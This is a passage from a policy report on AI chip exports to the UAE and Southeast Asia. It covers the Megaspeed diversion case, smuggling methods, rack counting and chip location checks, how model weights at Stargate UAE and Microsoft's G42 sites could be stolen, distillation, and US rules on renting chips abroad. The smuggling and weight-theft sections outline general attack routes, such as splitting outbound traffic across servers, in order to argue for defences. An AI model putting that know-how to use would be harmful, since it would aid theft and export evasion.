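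Gigabyte, the rack's Taiwanese maker, traced it to a Malaysian customer and said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai (The Business Times, *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026). Gigabyte described the rack as a licensed sample that went to Malaysia in late 2025 (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026). Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026).

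Somebody therefore very likely diverted this rack, but the evidence linking it to Megaspeed's missing chips is weaker. According to Cotton's letter, Megaspeed's orders from Nvidia ended in the summer of 2025. The sample left for Malaysia after that, so the rack may come from a separate purchase. The rack would also account for only 72 of the missing chips.

Reports about Megaspeed often mix chips that allegedly went to China with chips that stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers. Megaspeed leases capacity at many of its sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's findings. Nvidia called these services permitted cloud activity. Such leasing is remote access, a separate channel from moving chips to China, and US rules generally allowed it until November 2026.

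| Chips | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 86,000 | Nvidia cataloged them at Megaspeed's sites | Present when counted; Megaspeed reportedly rented some capacity to Alibaba |
| About 50,000 | Difference between customs records and Nvidia's count | Unaccounted for in public; US officials suspect diversion to China; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| One 72-chip rack and one server in Shanghai | Loan documents, with a serial number for the rack | Documented in China; the route and any link to Megaspeed's purchases are unproven |

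### The blacklisting and Megaspeed's denial

On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers who need a license for any goods covered by US export rules. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that BIS will normally refuse these licenses. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were helping to divert advanced chips or would do so later, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It did not state that any diversion had happened, and risk is enough for a listing. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, in which a conviction would require proof.

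The listing came during a scandal about a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. US officials suspect her of spying for China. Beijing rejects the allegation, and the attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Resolving the allegation may explain how Megaspeed got such good access to Nvidia, but it would not show where the missing chips are.

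Megaspeed calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and says that claims about its supply chain lack verifiable evidence. It says it cooperated with BIS inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could resolve most of the dispute if the lawyers match every serial number to an invoice and let BIS check the result. Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025. It found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed a crime, but its other inquiries continue, according to Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

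The blacklisting led DayOne, a large data center operator, to cut ties with Speedmatrix within about ten days, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). The listing can stop new deliveries, but it does nothing to recover the chips Megaspeed already had by then.

### How smugglers divert chips

Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and other middlemen, as Tom's Hardware explains, so several companies may own a server before it is first used. Smugglers usually start by setting up or recruiting a buyer in a country where the sale is easy. The buyer can be a shell company with little more than a director and an office address. It falsely tells the seller that a local data center will use the servers. If the seller accepts this, the first shipment looks ordinary.

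US prosecutors allege such a scheme in the largest criminal case so far. They accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the American server maker Supermicro, of routing $2.5 billion of servers toward China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, according to Fortune (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, alleges that the buyer could not "store or use" the quantities it ordered. A seller could have noticed this by comparing the order with the buyer's floor space and power supply.

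After delivery, someone repacks the goods and sends them on with new paperwork. In a case against the Texas company Hao Global, prosecutors said workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or about $270,000 on average, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Shipments this small are hard to spot among ordinary electronics.

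The final step is resale in China, where selling the chips is legal. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as small parts of much larger contracts, according to C4ADS. The final buyer may not know which country the chips were last shipped from, and investigators often don't know either. When Singapore brought a server fraud case in 2025, its law minister could not say whether Malaysia was the final destination or only a stop on the way, according to Fortune (2025).

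### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The researchers estimated this quantity in two ways. For the supply-side estimate, they added up the public allegations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered that figure to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They guessed that journalists and officials notice about a quarter of the total, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. For the demand-side estimate, they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each probably sells. The supply-side median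 was 530,000 and the demand-side median was 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates.

The rough agreement is reassuring, although both sides depend heavily on guesses about what remains hidden. The supply side also depends on very few cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged total, and Megaspeed alone for about 40 percent. If Megaspeed can show that it still has all its chips, the documented part of the estimate will shrink a lot. Even then, the other prosecutions and the open market in China would make it very hard to argue that smuggling is rare.

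### Could the same thing happen in the Gulf?

None of the twelve diversion cases that Epoch AI lists involves a Gulf data center company, and the transit countries that C4ADS names are all in Asia outside the Gulf. The closest thing to public evidence of diversion through the Gulf is a January 2025 Reuters report, in which an unnamed source said organized smugglers had sent AI chips to China from countries including the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. The report did not identify a company, shipment or quantity. No diversion from an Emirati or Saudi AI data center has been publicly documented.

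This absence is only weak evidence of safety, because the Gulf had few advanced chips until recently. Megaspeed's imports were also well under way before the press named the company.

Large-scale diversion should be harder at the new campus than at Megaspeed. Megaspeed rented space in other companies' data centers across several countries, and few people had heard of its owner. G42's ownership is well known, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the campus's first gigawatt. G42 also has far more to lose, because it needs new chips every year for a project worth tens of billions of dollars, and a smuggling scandal could end its supply.

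The comparison is less comforting for the rest of the UAE. The country is a major trading hub, and BIS has warned that smuggling networks might exploit its transport links. Emirati government agencies have also been able to buy advanced chips without a license since July 2026, and some may install small clusters in buildings that no American company operates. A smuggler would probably find it easier to pose as a buyer for one of these sites than to take racks out of Stargate UAE. A fake government customer would still have to pass the seller's checks, but those checks failed repeatedly in Southeast Asia.

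US policy toward the two regions has also moved in opposite directions. In November 2026 the Commerce Department was working on license requirements for Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Soeriaatmadja cites. The department had dropped such requirements for the main Emirati buyers four months earlier.

### Can someone just count the racks?

The Shanghai rack is a clear counterexample to the argument, made by supporters of the Gulf deals, that modern AI hardware is too big to disappear. A rack that can be shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can be shipped on to Shanghai in the same way. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that the chips come in two-ton racks, so it is easy to check that they are where they should be. Jensen Huang made a similar claim about smuggling.

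The argument that the chips would be easy to count is stronger. At 72 chips per rack, the 35,000 GB300s that Commerce approved for G42 would fill about 490 racks, which one person could count in an afternoon. Removing several thousand chips would leave dozens of rack spaces empty. The Abu Dhabi plan has an advantage because a few very large sites are much easier to inspect than hundreds of small ones.

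The inspector needs a list to compare the count with. The Megaspeed gap appeared only when reporters compared customs records with Nvidia's catalog. A visitor who saw 86,000 chips and did not know about the other 50,000 would have found nothing wrong. The inspector also has to check serial numbers and visit all of a company's sites at about the same time, or the company could show the same servers twice. The Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants set out non-working replica servers for auditors to find, so a good inspector would also ask to see the machines running.

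The risk of diversion also depends on who counts the chips. At Stargate UAE, the operators' software has to track which chips are available in order to assign work to them, so OpenAI and Oracle should notice missing hardware within minutes. This continuous count by American companies is probably the best protection against diversion at the campus. G42 counts the chips it runs itself, and its exemption does not require it to report the count to BIS. Nvidia can visit customers, though it earns money from selling to them and had found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed. American inspectors probably have the least access to chips that the Emirati armed forces buy.

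Counting racks also doesn't account for smaller parts. A GB300 rack contains 18 trays with four chips each, which a technician can slide out for repair. From the aisle, a rack with an empty or dead tray looks much like a full one. Repairs are common in large clusters. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips interrupted the work about 150 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would have about 2,000 such faults a year. Many wouldn't require a new part, but some boards will go back to the manufacturer, and the site will keep others as spares. A dishonest employee could report a working board as broken and sell it.

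Such theft would be slow. If 1 percent of 35,000 chips disappeared in a year, the loss would be 350 chips, enough for a university laboratory but far too few to train a leading model. Retired chips are a larger concern. After perhaps five years, an operator may replace a whole hall at once and have tens of thousands of old but working chips to dispose of. US export rules will still apply to them, so G42 could not legally sell them to China. But it could sell them to a buyer that needs no license, or that gets one by lying, and that buyer could move them on to China, as Megaspeed is suspected of doing. An operator can prevent this by recording the serial number of every board that leaves and destroying those it doesn't return or lawfully resell.

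### Asking the chip where it is

Chip location verification would replace some of these visits with a test over the network. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The landmark measures how long the exchange took.

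No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The chip can therefore be no farther away than

*maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.*

If a landmark in Abu Dhabi gets a valid answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out all of China. An answer from Shanghai, about 6,500 kilometers away, would take at least 43 milliseconds, and about 65 through optical fiber, where light travels a third more slowly. Slow equipment or a detour can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Landmarks in several places can narrow down the location further.

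The method is cheap and could run every day. It would have been very useful at Megaspeed, because BIS could have queried all 136,000 chips and looked for any that didn't respond or responded too slowly. But a chip that is switched off can't respond, so spares and boxed servers still need a physical check. A skilled attacker could also extract a chip's secret key and use it to respond from another device in Abu Dhabi, although doing this for thousands of chips would be difficult. The test also can't detect rented computing, since a chip in Abu Dhabi gives the same response whoever is using it.

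In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that monitors customers' chips and estimates their location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, which have stronger functions for verifying their identity. The software helps honest operators keep track of their equipment, but smugglers will not install it. While it is voluntary, a chip's failure to report its location is no reason for suspicion.

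Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law, and would make exporters tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Members of both parties back a version in the House of Representatives, but the act has not become law. Nvidia opposes building remote "kill switches" or secret access into its chips, because hackers could exploit them and foreign customers might lose trust. This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, but a much weaker one against a signed answer to a timing test, which gives nobody control over the chip.

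If G42 needs a new approval in April 2027, BIS could make it conditional on regular location checks, a list of serial numbers and a record of every board that leaves the site. BIS would not have to wait for Congress to do this.

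## Microsoft, OpenAI and G42: closed model weights kept in Abu Dhabi

Counting racks cannot reveal whether a model has been stolen, because its weights can be copied without moving any chips. Protecting the weights depends on controlling physical access to the data center, the server accounts and the encryption keys. In the UAE, American companies share that control with G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also the country's national security adviser. The companies have published only part of how they divide it. The two main arrangements are Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI and its partners, and Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42.

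### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in return for a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. G42 would move its data platform to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drafted in consultation with the US and Emirati governments but which binds only the two companies. In a November 2025 account of its Emirati business, Microsoft wrote that the agreement holds both companies to US standards or better for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and checks on customers.

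Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), which carried a Reuters interview with Smith. Microsoft could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through Emirati courts, a serious threat to a company with investments abroad. But Microsoft would first have to discover a theft and show that G42 was responsible, and a fine would not undo the theft.

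Smith told Reuters that in a second phase of the partnership, which had no firm timeline, Microsoft could export model weights with the Commerce Department's approval. The companies had not yet settled how to protect the weights. Smith said that nobody could encrypt weights while a model was using them, and that promising methods were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data center for the chips and weights, with its own entry restrictions.

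Microsoft did not publish its safeguards, which bothered members of Congress from the start. Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing. The House China Select Committee's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) warned that the deal could open a back door to China and described model weights and chips as technology that both friends and rivals want. The Select Committee wanted an official intelligence assessment before the deal went ahead.

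The US government approved chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE in September 2024. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the license required Microsoft to keep out people on US blacklists and anyone who worked for the Chinese government or an organization headquartered in China. It also prohibited training models there for users from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Keeping such people out helps protect model weights, but Axios reported no condition on which weights Microsoft could store there or how it had to store them.

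### Which weights Microsoft already runs in the UAE

G42 and its subsidiary Khazna build the data centers that Microsoft uses. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a study by researchers who visited the country, reports that the two companies were working on three in late 2024, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. The largest is the Ajman site, which Khazna is about to deliver. As of 2021, G42 owned 60 percent of Khazna, and the state-owned telecom company e& owned the rest. In 2024 e& still worked with Huawei, including on e&'s own data centers, and CSIS could not tell whether this work might affect American-run facilities.

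Microsoft imports the chips under its own licenses. By November 2025 it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, and had permission for 60,400 more. Together these equal about 26,000 H100s, if Microsoft converts by total processing performance. Microsoft wrote that it was using the chips it had already imported "to provide access to advanced AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic," open-source developers and Microsoft itself.

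That sentence is the best public evidence that closed weights are already in the UAE, since a chip must hold a model's weights to run it. The evidence is not conclusive, because Microsoft did not name any model or version and may have been describing its Emirati service loosely, with some requests going to data centers in other countries. If the sentence is literally true, the second phase, which had no timeline in May 2024, had begun within 18 months.

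Microsoft said its 2025 licenses were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards", but did not describe them or say who holds the keys to the weights. Those license conditions have probably lapsed, since Microsoft is among the American companies exempted in July 2026. Its agreement with G42 still applies, so a private contract may now provide much of the protection that an export license did before.

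### Who owns and runs Stargate UAE

Khazna is also developing the site of Stargate UAE, where G42 pays for the buildings and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the computing cluster. Cisco will supply network connections and security, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official Emirati statement on Mohamed bin Zayed's website.

It is less clear who will own the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user, but also mentions reports that G42, Oracle or both may buy the chips. By October 2025 the US government had approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 got its own license a month later. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told Congress about Emirati clusters "used and owned by G42",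 according to Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (2026), though he may have meant clusters other than Stargate UAE. Mixed ownership would fit all these accounts.

Everyday security depends more on who operates the hardware than on who owns it. If OpenAI controls the software and the encryption keys, G42 could own every chip and still be unable to read the weights on them. But an owner may have a say in who repairs broken servers and what happens to old drives, and both are opportunities to gain physical access to the hardware.

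| | Microsoft's data centers in the UAE | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Khazna develops it and probably leases it to Microsoft | Khazna develops it; G42 pays |
| Chips | Microsoft imports them | Probably G42, perhaps also Oracle |
| Network | Microsoft runs the cloud service; owner of the equipment and lines undisclosed | Cisco is the supplier; owner undisclosed |
| Operator | Microsoft | OpenAI and Oracle |
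| Keys to the weights | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Weights on site | Apparently models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft; versions undisclosed | Probably none yet; plans undisclosed |

In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available across the UAE and described computing capacity for people within 2,000 miles, but did not mention chip ownership, keys or weights. To serve those users from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to store the weights of at least one ChatGPT model there, but it could choose an older or smaller one and keep its best model in the United States. Engineers are still testing the first two buildings, so OpenAI has time to decide.

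### How someone could copy the weights

An intruder usually gets into the network with a stolen password or through a software flaw, then moves from machine to machine until he reaches a server that holds the weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) based partly on interviews with experts, says he can then send the weights out through the main network or through the separate one that administrators use to restart and repair machines. It adds that Chinese state hackers have stayed inside critical American networks undetected for months or even years.

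A skilled intruder in China can attack a data center in Texas as easily as one in Abu Dhabi, so this risk depends less on the country than the other risks do. But every new site gives intruders another group of administrators to deceive, and they need to breach only the weakest site that holds a given model. They also have many copies to target. A GB300 has about 280 gigabytes of memory, so four can barely hold a one-terabyte model, and eight leave room for users' conversations. If the first two buildings held 70,000 chips and all of them ran this model in groups of eight, they would hold more than 8,000 copies.

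Insiders already have some of the access that intruders want. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders, which OpenAI would not need to do in Abu Dhabi, so these leaks were much easier than a theft from a guarded server. They still show that a developer depends on its partners' employees, as well as its own, to protect its weights.

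Someone could also tamper with hardware before it reaches the building. IAPS worries about cables, cooling and power systems as well as chips, especially when they come from China. Hidden equipment could give an attacker a way into the servers or record electrical signals that reveal a key. According to Semafor, G42 says it uses only hardware from Western countries and keeps its computing servers physically separate from cameras and cooling systems. Separation is the more convincing precaution, because a Western brand may still buy its components in China.

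### If the host government wants a copy

The Emirati government could get its officers into the building without breaking in, by ordering an Emirati company to admit them or pressing an employee to help them. It also has some experience with covert access. CSIS recounts that the state and a company called DarkMatter spied on journalists, activists and dissidents, and that much of DarkMatter reportedly became part of G42 after a scandal in 2019.

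The UAE has a strong reason not to steal model weights, because discovery could end its supply of American technology, as with smuggled chips. It can also buy access to the same models. But a stolen copy would give it a model that OpenAI could not switch off, monitor or restrict. Theft would be most tempting during a serious dispute with Washington, when the UAE might expect to lose its supplies anyway and the threat of a cutoff would deter it less.

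War creates another opportunity to steal the weights. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and Stargate UAE stands near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to The Straits Times. After a strike, American staff might have to leave while soldiers, firefighters and repair crews go in. The chips' memory loses the weights soon after the power fails, but drives keep them, so OpenAI would have to rely on good encryption and on keys it can revoke remotely. If G42 spreads the later phases over several locations, fewer servers will be at risk in any one attack, but OpenAI and its partners will have more buildings to guard.

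### Why limits on outgoing traffic help

Weights are much harder to smuggle out than ideas, because nobody can memorize a terabyte. A network also needs time to carry it:

*time = size of the file in bits ÷ speed of the connection in bits per second.*

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good home connection, copying it out takes about 2.2 hours. If the operator limits outbound traffic to 1 megabit per second, copying takes about 93 days, which gives the operator more time to notice the theft. By the end of that period, a newer model may have made this one less valuable.

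The limit need not hurt the service, because text answers are small. At 200 characters per second for each user, which is faster than most people read, 1 megabit per second is enough for about 600 users at once. Images and video need far more, so an operator would have to loosen the limit on servers that produce them.

A limit on each server is not enough, however. Someone who controls 100 servers with copies of the same model could take a different hundredth from each and have the whole file in about 22 hours. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would halve the time and make the model only slightly worse. The operator therefore has to watch the total traffic from the site and look for servers that send data to unusual places. It also has to control the equipment that enforces the limit, since anyone who can change the settings can remove it.

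None of this stops a person from carrying model weights out on a memory card, which can hold a terabyte and is about the size of a fingernail. To prevent this kind of theft, a data center needs to search people at the door, use servers that reject unknown devices, and require technicians to destroy failed drives on site.

### Encryption while the model is running

Encrypting model weights in storage or in transit between data centers is routine. Protecting them while the model runs is harder, because the chip needs unencrypted weights to do its calculations. Smith described this gap in 2024. Confidential computing narrows it by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware, where even the server's administrator should not be able to read it.

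Suppose OpenAI kept its keys on a server in Texas. A chip in Abu Dhabi would send the server a report on its identity and software, signed with its built-in secret key, as in a location check. The server would check the signature and compare the software with an approved version. If both checks passed, it would send the key to the weights in a form that only this chip could open. The chip would then decrypt the weights and run the model. A G42 technician who copied the drive would get an unreadable file.

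Confidential computing protects well against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, as long as the chip and the approved software have no serious flaws. It protects much less against someone who can keep the machine and take it apart, and chipmakers generally don't promise that it will. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated some of these protections on Intel and AMD processors. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against the host government, the threat that increases most when the site is in a foreign country.

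How well a model can be protected also depends on the age of the hardware. Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its AI chips since the H100, but in January 2026 it presented its next rack system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as the first to extend that protection to all the processors in a rack and the links between them. Stargate UAE's partners chose the older GB300, so its first racks probably can't protect a large model as completely.

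G42 knows confidential computing well, though it has used it mainly to protect data other than model weights. Its subsidiary Core42 sells software that builds on Microsoft's confidential computing and encrypts Emirati customers' data. If an American court orders Microsoft to hand over such data, Microsoft can deliver only an encrypted version, according to Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions*. That protects Emirati customers from an American company and its government, whereas OpenAI needs to prevent the Emirati owner of a data center from reading its weights. The same chips could in principle do both, with the customer holding one key and OpenAI the other.

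This is why it matters who holds the encryption keys. If OpenAI alone holds them in the United States, it can refuse to release them after an alarm, and any server that loses power cannot reload the model. If G42 or an Emirati agency holds a copy, encryption protects the weights from outsiders but not from the host.

### Seals, guards and background checks

Tamper-evident hardware shows whether someone has opened it. The simplest kind is a numbered seal across a server case. More complex designs use sensors that erase the encryption keys when the case opens. A seal helps only if someone trustworthy inspects it soon after it is broken, and even then the weights may already have been copied. Sensors protect weights better because they act immediately, but they also cause false alarms during repairs, and large clusters need repairs every day.

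Microsoft's "vault within a vault" would reduce the number of people who can reach the servers. It depends on guards at the inner door who answer to Microsoft and would refuse an order from the Emirati police. A guard who lives in Abu Dhabi might find it hard to refuse, so the inner room should also have alarms that ring in another country.

Staff vetting has a similar weakness. A background check can uncover debts, false credentials or a former Chinese employer, but it won't help much if the UAE government gives an order to an honest Emirati technician. The American license conditions and G42's rules concentrate on people with ties to China, and Semafor reports that G42 does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centers. In late 2025, Microsoft had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, from 40 countries, and nearly 100 of the employees were engineers. Some foreigners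 in the UAE also depend on their employer for the right to live there.

Operators can require two people to approve access to the weights, preferably from different employers and with one of them outside the country, which makes pressuring any one person less useful. An Emirati agency would then have to persuade or deceive someone outside its jurisdiction. None of the companies has said whether it uses such a rule in the UAE.

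### G42's own safeguards

G42 says it will run its advanced American chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of rules and technical controls it developed with guidance from both governments. It says these controls include staff screening, limits on physical and network access, constant monitoring, and separation of regulated systems. Semafor reports that G42 has also hired US Defense Department contractors to attack its data centers and look for weaknesses.

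The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna built for Microsoft. The site used more than 100 controls from a standard US government catalog for information systems, along with the measures its export license required. The researchers found G42's description plausible but could not fully verify it. A G42 executive told them the company was losing customers to less careful competitors because compliance was so expensive. The Emirati government paid some delegates' travel costs, but the study is fairly critical of its host.

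CSIS's main concern, which also applies to American data centers, is that ordinary commercial security is designed to stop criminals and privacy breaches and may not withstand a determined foreign intelligence service. The study cites a RAND analysis which found that protecting model weights requires much higher standards than AI companies and cloud providers were meeting anywhere. IAPS adds that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers, so outsiders have no suitable benchmark for judging G42's claim that its controls are a "gold standard".

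Semafor's reporter suggested that data centers in the United States might be at greater risk from Chinese hackers than G42's, given how much work G42 had to do to win Washington's approval. That could be true of some sites, but the comparison leaves out the risk from the company and the government that control the building. A test by outside contractors is weak evidence of what the owner could do.

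In February 2026, G42 announced that it also intends to track the location and use of its American chips cryptographically and share the results with US authorities. Helberg praised the plan as a voluntary model that could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to the clusters. The system could help a great deal with missing chips and disguised customers. It might not reveal the theft of a copied AI model, because the thief could use an authorized server and account while the chips run normally. The announcement gave no date for the system to be running.

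The Commerce Department could have made G42's claims easier to judge by publishing the security conditions on its November 2025 license. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended this. Details of alarms and guard posts would help attackers, but the government could safely disclose who holds the keys, whether outsiders audit the site, and how quickly G42 has to report a break-in. Now that the license requirement has ended, publishing the old conditions would show only what G42 once had to do.

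### Imitating a model from its answers

A competitor can train its own model on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation, without a copy of the weights. The new model is usually weaker than the original, and the competitor still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from. But buying answers costs far less than the research and failed experiments behind the original.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. At a thousand words each, those exchanges would total roughly 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the terabyte in the example above. They would also leave the data center as ordinary answers to customers, so a limit on outgoing traffic would not stop them.

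The location of the weights makes no difference here, and guards and encrypted memory offer no protection. The developer has to look for suspicious accounts, limit how much each account can query the model, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model.

### The US export control on weights

When Smith gave his interview in May 2024, no US regulation restricted the export of AI models. BIS created one in January 2025 as part of the Diffusion Rule. It gave the weights of the most advanced closed models their own export classification number, ECCN 4E091. These numbers identify goods or technology that may need a license.

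The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about a month to perform that many. BIS left out models with published weights. It also left out closed models weaker than the best published one, since a license can't protect an ability that anyone can download. As open models improved, the control would have stopped covering the closed models they surpassed. Companies could still let foreign customers use a model over the network, because the customers receive only its answers.

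The White House said that security standards would allow companies to store and use such weights safely around the world, so the control was not meant to ban foreign data centers. A company that wanted to run its best model in Abu Dhabi would have had to consider the government's standards before sending the weights there.

BIS did not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so Microsoft faced no enforced control on model weights when it described its Emirati service in November 2025. BIS formally removed the classification on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The removal changed little in practice, though companies no longer have to wonder whether BIS might start enforcing the control. BIS still has general powers over dangerous uses and blacklisted users.

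If the control on model weights had been enforced, BIS could have asked, before a developer sent its weights abroad, who would hold the encryption keys and who could enter the server room. OpenAI, Microsoft and their Emirati partners can now settle those matters by private contract. Even an enforced control would not have stopped theft, because it relied on developers applying for licenses.

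## Chinese developers renting chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule against it

A Chinese developer can use American chips without smuggling any hardware. It can rent a few thousand of them in another country, send its data and training program over the network, and download the finished model. Until November 2026, US export rules seldom prevented this. An interim rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for large rentals to Chinese companies. It applies in the UAE too, where the earlier limits on Chinese users had lapsed in July.

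### Why renting a chip was not an export

US export controls apply when goods leave the United States, move between foreign countries, or change hands or uses within one. A customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Kuala Lumpur without any of these happening. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through a cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software, so a company could let foreigners use a program on its server if they could not download it or receive its code.

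Those opinions date from a time when most cloud customers wanted websites, storage or scientific calculations. They still applied after BIS restricted AI chips, so from November 2023 a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy a single H100 but could rent 10,000 without one.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the license requirement for the strongest chips was still in force. Companies had some reason to doubt this, because the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, and BIS had then stopped enforcing that rule. BIS also presumes that it will refuse such licenses, under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January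 2026. Buying abroad was therefore nearly impossible for a Chinese company that obeyed the law, which made renting more attractive.

### Rentals in Indonesia and Malaysia

The best-documented rentals are in Southeast Asia. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data center in Jakarta. Aivres, an American server maker with ties to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur, had sold the 32 racks that held them to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for about $100 million. The customer for the computing was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care. The newspaper's account did not show that any of the companies involved had broken US law.

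The same newspaper described another case in June 2025. That March, four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, or about 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight. The engineers planned to carry the results home, so data traffic between Malaysia and China would have revealed little of what they were doing.

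ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, works on a much larger scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a Southeast Asian firm called Aolani Cloud. Alibaba's reported leases at Megaspeed's sites are another example of a Chinese company renting chips abroad.

Chinese developers seem to depend heavily on chips rented abroad. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot might exaggerate to discourage further controls. But the claim is consistent with how much Chinese companies have been willing to spend abroad.

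### Chinese customers in the Gulf

Much less is public about the Gulf. Neither G42 nor Humain publishes a list of customers, and press reports have not named a Chinese developer that rents advanced American chips from either. Even the American customer in Humain's 50-megawatt contract is unnamed.

Chinese cloud companies operate in the region, including Alibaba's cloud division, which has run a data center in Dubai since 2016. The 2023 export controls barred it from buying the most powerful American chips for that site, but until recently it could have rented them from an Emirati operator. An overseas office with local engineers and customers but too few chips would be a natural first client for a Gulf operator with spare capacity.

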